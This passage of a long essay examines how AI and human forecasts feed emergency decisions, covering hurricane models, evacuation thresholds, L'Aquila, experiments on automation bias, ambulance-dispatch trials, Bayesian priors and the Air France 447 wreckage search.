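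Human forecasters no longer predict a hurricane's track better than the best model. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast beat the leading consensus aids, but DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model beat the official forecast from two to five days ahead. In 2026, through 6 September, it had smaller track errors than the official forecast and all other public guidance across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

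Specialists and models are more closely matched on intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, the specialists beat every model 12 and 96 hours ahead and were about level with DeepMind's at other lead times. They also did better on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. The centre scores these forecasts by dividing hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so a forecaster who catches six of ten episodes and gives two false alarms scores 6/12, or 0.5. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models the centre compared them with in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. But AI models were in operational use for only the last of those seasons, and some Pacific samples were small.

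The specialists' other advantage is steadiness. Individual models can "wildly flip" between one run and the next, Brown told AFP in the interview published by The Straits Times. A county that starts an evacuation on one run and cancels it on the next wastes money and frustrates the public. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track forecasts four and five days ahead changed less from cycle to cycle than those of the main American, European and British models and two consensus aids. The official forecasts also had lower errors than most of these models, which suggests that they weren't steady simply because forecasters ignored new evidence. The comparison did not name DeepMind's model, so whether people are steadier than that model remains open.

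According to Brown, specialists still decide which models best represent a particular storm and how to blend them. They also use live aircraft and satellite data to judge the storm's current structure. AI models fail in different ways, so forecasters need to know each model's weaknesses. In 2025, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted storm tracks very well but had basically no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who knew this could use the predicted path and ignore the predicted winds.

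Once forecasters can describe what a model gets wrong, engineers can often correct it. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* describes the same weakness in a model set up like the operational one, which greatly underestimated how strong storms would become. The centre then trained a second system to predict the first one's errors. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that, on 2025 storms not used in training, the corrected forecasts performed about as well as leading operational guidance. The argument from human knowledge is therefore stronger for new or local facts than for general experience.

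People and software did well together in forecasting Hurricane Melissa, which reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. Four days before landfall, the official forecast had a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the hurricane centre's parent agency. DeepMind's model predicted the track as well or slightly better. The specialists could see the model's output, so the two records are not independent and do not show how the official forecast would have done without it.

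### The forecast and the evacuation order

These forecasts inform the state and local emergency managers who run the response. The hurricane centre issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or a storm surge to arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before. Authorities such as counties decide whether to tell residents to evacuate.

Their decision requires facts that better forecasts of a storm's track do not supply. In the Atlantic in 2025, official forecasts of a storm's position two days ahead were wrong by 53 nautical miles (about 100 kilometres) on average, easily enough to change which county gets the worst surge. Suppose a county needs 48 hours to evacuate its low-lying districts, and forecasts improve by a day, so that three-day forecasts are as accurate as two-day forecasts are now. The county could order the evacuation a day earlier with the same forecast error,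 or keep its timetable and order fewer people out. The better choice depends on its roads, buses and hospitals, and on how residents responded to the last false alarm.

Local officials are the people most likely to know such things, but they also make mistakes. After Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, the news site Grist reported that an emergency manager in Alabama had used a chatbot to make a graphic of a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, threatening the county's coast. The graphic was wrong, and the manager knew the county but not enough meteorology to check it. Grist also described the mudslide that killed 23 people in Montecito, California, following a 2017 wildfire. Santa Barbara County had told people in the voluntary evacuation zone to stay alert and be ready to leave, when most of them should have left at once.

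Local knowledge justifies discretion only where officials have it and use it. One way to check is to ask officials what fact would make them depart from the action the forecast usually implies. The answer should be something others can verify, such as a closed bridge, rather than a general feeling that the forecast is too gloomy.

### Too few cases to test a rule

Even in 2025, a below-average year, the hurricane centre issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic, so its specialists soon learn how a model behaves. Officials in a town that faces an evacuation once or twice a decade have far fewer chances to learn this.

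Suppose a town's flood plan requires an evacuation whenever the forecast reaches 10%, and its action threshold is 7%. After 30 forecasts of 10%, which would take at least 150 years to collect, two floods have occurred. The probability of exactly two floods is about 23% if the true chance at each forecast is 10%, and about 26% if it is only 5%. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so this record is almost no help in telling whether the true chance is 10%, in which case the town should evacuate, or 5%, in which case it should stay.

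Earthquakes are harder still. After an earthquake at L'Aquila in central Italy killed more than 300 people in April 2009, the government asked a commission of ten scientists from nine countries to advise on forecasting. Their report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), shows how much testing a forecast depends on the number of cases. The day after the main shock, Italian seismologists began issuing 24-hour aftershock forecasts as a scientific test. The region had thousands of aftershocks in the following months, and later statistical tests found that the forecasts had tracked them reliably. There was no such record for large earthquakes that don't follow a bigger one, and the commission judged that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to long-term hazard maps for civil protection.

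Adding more people to a trial does not solve this. Aitken and colleagues imagine a regional flood that is forecast with 80% probability but does not happen. However many farmers took part, the trial would measure only the cost of their precautions, because they would all have had the same dry season. To estimate the value of the forecast, researchers would have to pool results from several years and regions.

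Human judgement is also hard to assess when emergencies are rare. A mayor who has never ordered an evacuation has no better record than an untested rule, and the rule is easier to test on thousands of simulated floods. Engineers could run such simulations for aircraft collision avoidance because they had good models of how aircraft and pilots behave. AI weather models now allow something similar for storms, since they can re-forecast decades of past seasons with little computing power. However, a model may look misleadingly skilful on years included in its training data. The monsoon researchers found no evidence that their AI models did significantly better on those years, but they also tested the blend on 1965 to 1978, before the models' training data begins, and found smaller gains.

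When a rule has been poorly tested, how far to trust it should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Such a trigger may still be good enough to put ambulance crews on standby, but when the decision is whether to evacuate a city, it should only prompt officials to meet.

### Who chooses the threshold

By the end of March 2009, small earthquakes had worried the people of L'Aquila for about three months, and a local technician had made predictions from radon measurements, at least two of which were false alarms. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international inquiry, describes the events in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013). Before the government's risk commission met in the city on 31 March, a civil protection official who was not a seismologist told a press conference that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. This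 was wrong, because the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake, perhaps 100-fold, but the chance was still so low that an alarm would have been false more than 99 times in 100.

In Jordan's view, the authorities had let themselves be drawn into a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake was coming, which nobody could answer. Their reassurances sounded like a promise of safety and later led to a manslaughter trial. After another strong tremor a few hours before the earthquake, Vincenzo Vittorini and his wife discussed whether to follow local custom and spend the night outdoors with their nine-year-old daughter. He remembered the official statements and persuaded them to stay inside. The building collapsed, killing his wife and daughter.

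A night outdoors would have been a minor hardship for that family, so even a small probability might have justified it. An honest statement that the danger was far above normal but still low would have let them weigh it for themselves. The mayor had no reason to evacuate the city on the same information. The monsoon result also applies to the family's decision in this emergency, which they could make without getting in anyone else's way.

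Jordan concludes that science advisers should describe the hazard, and civil authorities should weigh the benefits of protection against the losses from false alarms and missed events. His commission found that scientists could best keep these roles separate by giving probabilities instead of saying whether an earthquake would happen. The roles should be separate because whoever sets the threshold for action has to decide, for example, whether a shopkeeper should lose a week's trade to protect a neighbour in an older building. Seismologists have no special authority on such questions and cannot be voted out.

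A forecast that is only meant to inform officials can still influence their decision, because scientists have to choose the period, area and size of earthquake it covers, and these choices affect how alarming it sounds. For example, the same forecast could be given as a 0.2% chance today, a 1.4% chance over a week if the daily chance stays the same, or perhaps 100 times the usual chance. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024), a review of systems around the world, notes that setting up a system involves several nontrivial choices. Officials should at least see more than one of these figures and know who chose the one in the headline.

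Practitioners object more bluntly that a bare probability is little use to an official who has to act. Much of the evidence comes from flood warnings. Tran, Huan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision‐Making and Community Actions* that most warning systems concentrate on predicting water levels and leave users to work out the response. They cite a review of six of this century's worst weather disasters, in which the forecasts were adequate or fairly good but the warnings did not reach people or did not lead to action. Before Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013, forecasters predicted the landfall accurately two days ahead, but many residents did not understand the term "storm surge", and more than 7,000 people died.

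Jordan and colleagues, writing for the earthquake commission, noted that there was no formal method for turning earthquake probabilities into protective actions, and that most earlier work had assumed probabilities would be high. They recommended that public authorities decide which losses to accept, with an independent panel of experts to interpret the forecasts for them. The panel would meet in quiet periods as well as during a crisis. They also recommended published protocols setting out which actions would follow at which probability, supported by cost-benefit analysis.

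Such a protocol lets a town act on low probabilities. Suppose the chance of a damaging earthquake today is 0.5%. That is too low to justify an evacuation if the threshold for evacuating is 5%. But opening a heated sports ground for people who would rather not sleep at home might cost $50,000 and prevent $20 million of losses if the earthquake happened. The threshold for opening it would then be 0.25%, so the town should open it.

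A protocol of this kind can contain triggers. If the elected council chooses the losses and approves the thresholds in advance, the judgement remains public even when the action starts automatically. The argument from public values therefore rules out thresholds that a forecaster or software company chooses without authorisation, but it does not show that a person must decide during the emergency. A person must decide then only if something arises that the council could not settle in advance, such as an unforeseen road blockage or conflict between two groups.

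Tran and colleagues would go further than the commission and involve users in making the forecast. In their proposed framework, which is still untested, emergency managers would tell forecasters what lead times and locations they need, and software would combine the flood forecast with stated preferences to compare possible actions. This could help officials far more than a percentage would. It would also move more of the value judgement into the software, where officials might no longer notice it.

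### Software that recommends the order

Some companies already sell tools that use forecasts to recommend orders. In July 2026 the Californian firm Ladris (2026) announced Ladris Prime, which it says takes in live data during a wildfire and continuously calculates a recommended sequence of evacuation orders. An incident commander, the officer in charge of the response, reviews and issues each order. Ladris says Prime does not act independently or communicate directly with field units. That makes it advisory, the second step of the scale, where the software recommends an action.

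Software that recommends the order in which to evacuate people, unlike a map of the fire, in effect weighs some people's risk against others'. Suppose there is one road out, with 200 frail residents near the flames and 2,000 people farther away who will soon fill the road. Evacuating the 200 first protects those in most immediate danger, but evacuating the 2,000 first might save more people in total if the fire turns. A commander needs to know how the software weighed these risks.

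Ladris is running Prime with a small group of government partners while it refines its models, ahead of a wider release for the 2027 fire season. The announcement contains no test results, so it is evidence only of what the company intends. The independent research that Tran and colleagues bring together supports the need for better decision help, at least for floods, but does not test Prime. A direct test could replay past fires, give Prime only the information available at each moment, and compare its orders with those the commanders gave. Fire behaviour experts and local officials could then judge both sets of orders without knowing which came from Prime.

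Emergency managers are also getting their first general guidance on such tools. In August, the Markle Foundation (2026), with Aspen Digital and the research organisation RAND, released *AI for Disasters + Emergencies: A Way Forward* (the AIDE report). The foundation's announcement presents AI as a way to inform decisions that people continue to make. The report recommends six actions: a summit, an education programme, a playbook, pilot projects, research and an alliance of organisations. Most of these build skills and contacts, but the pilots and research could also measure whether commanders make better decisions with a recommendation than with the forecast alone.

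Ladris says that conditions in a fire can change in seconds and offers this as a reason to use its product. Such rapid change could also limit how closely a commander can review each order before issuing it. Tests would need to measure that review under realistic pressure.

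## Do people treat a recommendation as advice?

Ladris Prime formally only advises the commander, but whether that is true in practice depends on what the commander does when the tool is wrong. Commanders may show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what it does not flag. They may also ignore good advice, in which case the tool changes nothing.

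An agency can seldom detect either failure from its ordinary records, because someone who agrees with a tool may have checked its recommendation carefully or not at all. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control who sees a recommendation and whether it is correct.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave word puzzles to 290 people in the UK. For each puzzle, participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, one also got an explanation, and one got tools for exploring other interpretations instead of the explanation. The last group used a "hypothesis-driven" display, the researchers' term for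 one that let people explore the evidence and its uncertainty but gave no recommendation.

The groups did not differ measurably in accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller showed this using signal detection theory, which separates two things that an accuracy score combines: how well someone can tell the two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, d′) and how much evidence they need before they say yes (the criterion, c).

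d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Suppose two duty officers each judge 100 days that end in a flood and 100 that do not:

| | Floods warned of | False alarms | Correct calls | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 90 | 34 | 156 of 200 | 1.69 | −0.43 |
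| Officer B | 66 | 10 | 156 of 200 | 1.69 | +0.43 |

Officers A and B are equally accurate and equally good at telling flood days from other days, but A misses 10 floods and B misses 34. That difference matters a great deal to a town where a missed flood costs 20 times as much as an evacuation.

People who saw a plain recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than people working alone. The difference was 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. The hypothesis-driven display made a difference of only 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If officer B's criterion fell by 0.34 and nothing else changed, B would miss about 23 floods instead of 34 and give about 17 false alarms instead of 10.

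Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it need not do harm. People in their experiment were very reluctant to say yes to begin with, and in an emergency with a low action threshold, a push towards yes could save lives. However, nobody chose the new threshold. An agency may have calculated from its costs and losses that it should act at 5%, then bought a display that leads its staff to act at a different probability.

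The evidence for the hypothesis-driven display is weaker than the evidence against recommendations. Its estimated effect differed from that of the plain recommendation by only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06. People also took longer with it, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 with the plain recommendation. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were all lay people who differed in how much they knew about the subject of the puzzles.

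### When the advice is wrong

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice measure automation bias more directly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

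In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are percentages of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

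Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, so part of what the researchers counted as bias may have been sensible. Still, the gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, whereas the public made almost no distinction.

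The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high. If it were right, ignoring good advice would be a far bigger problem than following bad advice. The study seems to count trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Five easier rounds for 702 people, with AI advice in about 45% of them, come to roughly 1,580 trials, and the study analyses 1,592, so it does not appear to have excluded those trials.

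Effort also affects how people respond to advice. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct errors attributed to an AI when correcting them took extra work. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told them an AI had extracted the figures, but had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

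Those with the extra work let more errors through, as the safety report says, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and accuracy did not differ after adjustment for other factors. So the extra work mainly changed people's criterion, much as a recommendation did in the word puzzles. An agency should therefore make overriding a recommendation no more work than accepting it, unless it wants fewer overrides.

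The kind of error people catch may matter more than the number. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, but 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the accounting rules. An emergency manager might likewise notice a misspelt street name in an evacuation plan and miss a wrong assumption about how fast the fire will spread. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. Beck and colleagues also found that people who liked AI accepted more errors, although fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey. All participants saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how well they would have done without them.

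People reject wrong advice less often when they have less time. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

People can also check every suggestion and still overlook what the tool has left out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) describes experts labelling passages of text. When the software found the right passage but suggested the wrong label, the typical expert accepted that label only 17% of the time. But where the software suggested nothing, experts who used it labelled a median of 58% of the passages that needed a label, compared with 74% for experts without it. Similarly, a dispatcher could be good at dismissing poor alerts but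 relax too much during a call that triggers none.

### Alerts that changed almost nothing

The best-known trial of AI advice in an emergency service found the opposite problem. From September 2018 to December 2019, software at Copenhagen's emergency medical centre analysed live calls and updated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Calls in which the probability passed a fixed threshold were randomly assigned to show the dispatcher an alert or no alert. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 654 eligible calls in which a national registry confirmed an arrest.

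Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alert did not make them noticeably faster either. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, while dispatchers who saw no alert did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

One likely reason is that 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts assigned to be shown were false, meaning the patient was not in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers also had no way to tell a correct alert from a false one, because the software gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have given dispatchers more training.

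The trial also had little room to show a benefit, because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests. Even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point improvement the researchers had planned the trial to detect. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with a change in recognition from a fall of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

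It is not obvious that the dispatchers should have obeyed the alerts. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. Had the dispatchers acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens (an increase of 2.7%), or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Under the cost-loss rule, obeying every alert would be worthwhile if recognising one more arrest during the call was worth more than 28 needless emergency responses. Many people would accept that exchange, but a dispatcher with callers waiting might reasonably hesitate, and the emergency service had left the decision to each dispatcher.

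### A recommendation that dispatchers usually followed

More recent evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) searched for studies published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found only one other randomised trial, which had a quite different result.

That trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), ran at two dispatch centres in central Sweden from 2021 to 2024. It covered 1,245 occasions when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on a screen, and the software calculated a risk score for each. In a random half of cases, it also marked the patient with the highest score. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken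 the calls and sent the ambulance.

Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest score in 80.9% of cases when the software showed its scores and in 54.0% when it hid them. Their decisions also improved somewhat. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the tool and 62.5% without it. Sickness was judged by vital signs, mostly taken when the crew arrived. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, because ties counted as correct.

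The evidence that decisions improved is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can change whether the result is statistically significant. They also stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 cases so that one of them could finish a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate this trial as having a high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns. When the software hid the scores, some Swedish dispatchers may have pressed the button again to get a new random assignment that showed them. But the change in what dispatchers chose, from 54.0% to 80.9%, is too large for such problems to explain easily.

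The trials cannot show why dispatchers followed one tool and not the other, but the tools differed in what they required of people. The Swedish dispatchers had to choose somebody anyway, and the software gave a recommendation when they requested one. In Copenhagen, the alert came in the middle of a call, following it meant doing something extra, and more than four in five alerts were wrong.

Both tools were designed to advise, but the Swedish tool's recommendations came much closer to being the default, even though dispatchers had time to talk to colleagues and could click for more detail on each patient. An agency therefore cannot tell from a product's label or stated level of automation how much its recommendations will influence decisions.

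The Swedish screen also showed the model's confidence, in red when it was high and orange when it was low. Dispatchers took little notice of this, following 81.7% of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, even though the model picked the sickest patient in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and only 67.4% of low-confidence ones.

### Advice with a probability attached

Showing people a number may work better than showing them a colour. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they iced over. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some groups also saw an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty, advice on whether to salt,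 or both.

Advice alone did not improve their decisions. Adding the uncertainty estimate led people to salt more often when they should and less often when they should not. The group with both the advice and the estimate made the best decisions.

The same researchers then varied how often the advice was a false alarm, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice, but adding a probability made them follow it more often and make better decisions. One plausible reason is that advice to salt looks like a mistake when the night stays mild, unless the manager already knew that the chance of ice was only 20%.

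These findings seem to conflict with the word-puzzle results, where explanations that included cues about uncertainty were associated with the largest shift in criterion, but the tasks differed. The salting task had known costs, and acting at a low probability was often worthwhile, so a greater willingness to act counted as an improvement. The puzzles had no such costs, and their cues concerned uncertainty about the AI's answer, whereas the road managers saw uncertainty about the weather. For an agency with agreed thresholds, the salting experiments are the closer comparison, and their results support showing the recommendation and the probability together. But the experiments were games with low stakes and ample time, and nobody seems to have repeated them with dispatchers during live calls.

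### Experts at their own work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no stake in the task. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why nine studies found the bias and four did not. Of the nine, five recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave experts a task unrelated to their jobs. Three tested experts on realistic work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that did not find the bias also tested experts on realistic work.

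This pattern gives some support to agencies that rely on experienced staff, but it comes from counting a few dissimilar studies without comparing the size of their effects. The subgroups of studies that found bias also add up to ten, not nine. Online workers differ from professionals in more than expertise; for example, they often earn more by working faster.

Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most of the studies that found bias involved predictions, which are harder to check than a diagnosis because the outcome hasn't happened yet and some relevant facts are missing from the data. In emergency forecasting, experts are doing their own work, which may reduce bias, but they are making predictions, often in a hurry, which may increase it. The Swedish dispatchers were professionals doing their usual work, and the recommendation still changed their choices substantially. Since their decisions probably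 improved, this looks more like useful reliance than bias. The survey's result is a reason to test a tool on the staff who will use it, even if they are experienced.

People may be more likely to treat a recommendation as advice if they form their own view before seeing it. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, and that several studies found people used AI more appropriately and made better decisions when they formed a view beforehand. A flood officer with an hour to spare could write down a provisional decision before opening the recommendation, but an ambulance dispatcher usually would not have time.

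### Time to check

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must, among other conditions, let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies this test.

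The FDA treats time-critical use as a reason to regulate the software as a device, because a professional who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review anything. A tool that fails the test is not exempt, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, but failing does not ban it.

An alert like Copenhagen's would have difficulty qualifying on both counts, since it gave no reasons and called for a decision within seconds. The Swedish tool is harder to classify because dispatchers could open further details about each risk score and had more time. They took a median of 96 seconds to send the ambulance after selecting the patients, compared with 202 seconds when the software hid the scores. It is unknown whether they used those 96 seconds to examine the basis of the recommendation.

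The guidance's reasoning also applies to flood and wildfire tools, although the guidance does not cover them. If a commander has no time to check a recommended evacuation order, the agency should test the tool as strictly as an automatic one. The human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems also achieves little if the overseer has only ten seconds to review a recommendation. Even with enough time, seeing the reasons for a recommendation does not guarantee a better decision. In the word puzzles, people who saw an explanation moved furthest from the criterion used by people who worked alone.

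### What an agency can measure

The agreement rate, the share of recommendations that match what staff decide, is the easiest figure to collect. By itself it is weak evidence that the recommendations influence staff, because people and software often reach the same conclusion independently. The 80.9% agreement in the Swedish trial is informative only because the trial also measured 54.0% agreement with the scores hidden. An agency can get that baseline by running a new tool for some months without showing staff its output. Randomly choosing when staff see the output is better, since other things may change between the months when it is hidden and the months when it is shown.

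The override rate has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure whether the overrides were correct. Suppose two dispatch centres each receive 1,000 recommendations between two options, 900 of them correct, and each overrides 100, so both have an agreement rate of 90%. If one centre overrides exactly the 100 wrong recommendations, all 1,000 of its decisions are correct. If the other overrides at random, on average it corrects 10 wrong recommendations but reverses 90 correct ones, leaving 820 correct decisions.

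The two centres differ in the quality of their overrides, which an agency can describe by how often staff override wrong recommendations and how often they override correct ones. Staff at the first centre override all the wrong recommendations and none of the correct ones, while staff at the second override 10% of each. If the two rates are about equal, staff are not distinguishing wrong recommendations from correct ones, however often they intervene.

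Spangler and colleagues report enough data for a rough version of this check. Dispatchers overrode about 126 of the 660 recommendations they saw. If they had followed every one, 72.2% of the first ambulances would have gone to the sickest patient instead of 68.3%, a difference of about 26 cases. On balance, the overrides made the choice worse. Some may still have been justified, for example if a nurse heard something in a caller's voice that the vital signs did not capture.

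To calculate such rates, an agency has to find out what happened to the people it did not put first, as the Swedish researchers did. It should also review a sample of cases in which the tool recommended nothing, because records of overrides don't include cases the tool failed to flag. If wrong recommendations are rare, the agency can use drills to test its staff. A service that receives 200 recommendations a year from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time will see only 10 errors, too few to judge how well its staff catch them. Trainers can plant 50 errors in simulated cases, including some that staff can detect only if they understand the hazard.

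When a recommendation to act is based on a low probability of disaster, most overrides of it will look right afterwards. If officials in the riverside town overrode recommendations to evacuate at a forecast probability of 7.5%, they would seem right more than nine times in ten, but each override would cost the town $1 million on average. The agency should therefore judge these overrides by their total cost over many cases. If it has had only a few, it should judge them by whether the official knew something specific that the forecast had left out.

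## How much can the choice of prior change the answer?

The case for evacuating the riverside town depends on the 2% prior used to calculate the 7.5% chance of a damaging flood. Suppose two hydrologists disagree about that prior. One uses the whole flood record and puts the chance of a damaging flood on a day like this at 1%. The other gives more weight to recent wet years and puts it at 3%. Both accept the 5% action threshold and the gauge reading's likelihood ratio of 4.

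| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0404 | 3.9% | Wait |
| 2% | 0.0204 | 0.0816 | 7.5% | Evacuate |
| 3% | 0.0309 | 0.1237 | 11.0% | Evacuate |

So the hydrologists would give the mayor opposite advice from the same gauge reading. A duty officer who sees only the posterior cannot tell that a different prior would have reversed the advice, and a language model asked for a forecast may not have an explicit prior.

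### The prior at which the decision changes

The officer can find out by running Bayes' rule backwards. The town should evacuate when the posterior odds exceed the odds at the action threshold, so the break-even value of the prior is given by

break-even prior odds = odds at the action threshold ÷ likelihood ratio

For the town this is 0.0526 ÷ 4, or 0.0132, which is a probability of about 1.3%, or one such day in 77.

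The break-even prior is more useful to an official than a list of posteriors. With the list, the official has to guess which row is true. With the break-even prior, the official only has to judge whether a damaging flood follows more than one in 77 days like this one. Old records or a retired engineer may be able to help settle that, even if nobody can say whether the true figure is 2% or 3%. The break-even prior also shows which disagreements matter. Hydrologists who say 2% and 5% don't need to resolve their difference, because the town should leave in either case. The break-even value depends on the likelihood ratio and the threshold (with a likelihood ratio of 10 it would be about 0.5%), so analysts also need to vary several assumptions together.

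If the hydrologists cannot agree on a prior, an official may still be able to decide by comparing the costs of being wrong. On average, evacuating costs the town $0.45 million more than staying if the 1% prior is right, but $2.4 million less if the 3% prior is right. An official who finds the two priors equally credible should therefore evacuate.

### Three accounts of where an aircraft fell

In a search, the prior is a map that gives each place a probability, and the choices behind it are harder to see. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the South Atlantic on 1 June 2009, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. By the summer of 2010, searches of the seabed had failed to find the wreckage. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, asked a team mostly from Metron, an American consultancy, to work out where it probably lay. There were no survivors left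 to rescue, but the team used a modified version of the software the US Coast Guard uses to plan searches for people missing at sea.

Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain how they built the map. The BEA had calculated that the aircraft could not have travelled more than 40 nautical miles from its last reported position. Inside that circle, the team combined three distributions:

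| Distribution | Basis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every place in the circle is equally probable | 0.35 |
| Past crashes | Nine aircraft that lost control at cruising altitude, all of which came down within 20 nautical miles | 0.35 |
| Reverse drift | Bodies recovered from the surface, traced back through estimated winds and currents | 0.30 |

The prior for any place was the weighted sum of the three. The team chose the weights by judgement after talking to BEA analysts, and gave drift the lowest weight because the currents were so uncertain.

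These weights mattered a good deal. The uniform distribution puts 6% of the probability within 10 nautical miles of the last reported position. The past-crash distribution, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles in each direction, puts 54% there. With equal weights, the combined figure is 30%. It would have been 16% if the team had favoured the uniform distribution by four to one, and 45% if it had favoured the past-crash distribution by the same ratio. No experiment could have settled the choice because, as Stone and colleagues point out, nobody can repeat the crash 1,000 times and record where the aircraft lands.

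### What each failed search changed

The team represented the prior by 75,000 points, all with the same weight at first. A failed search is evidence against the places it would probably have covered well, so after each one the software recalculated:

new weight = old weight × chance of missing a wreck at that point, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

Suppose an area has a 40% chance of containing the wreck, and a search that would find it there nine times out of ten finds nothing. Before the search, there was a 4% chance that the wreck was in the area and would be missed, and a 60% chance that it was elsewhere. The area's probability is now 4 divided by 64, or about 6%.

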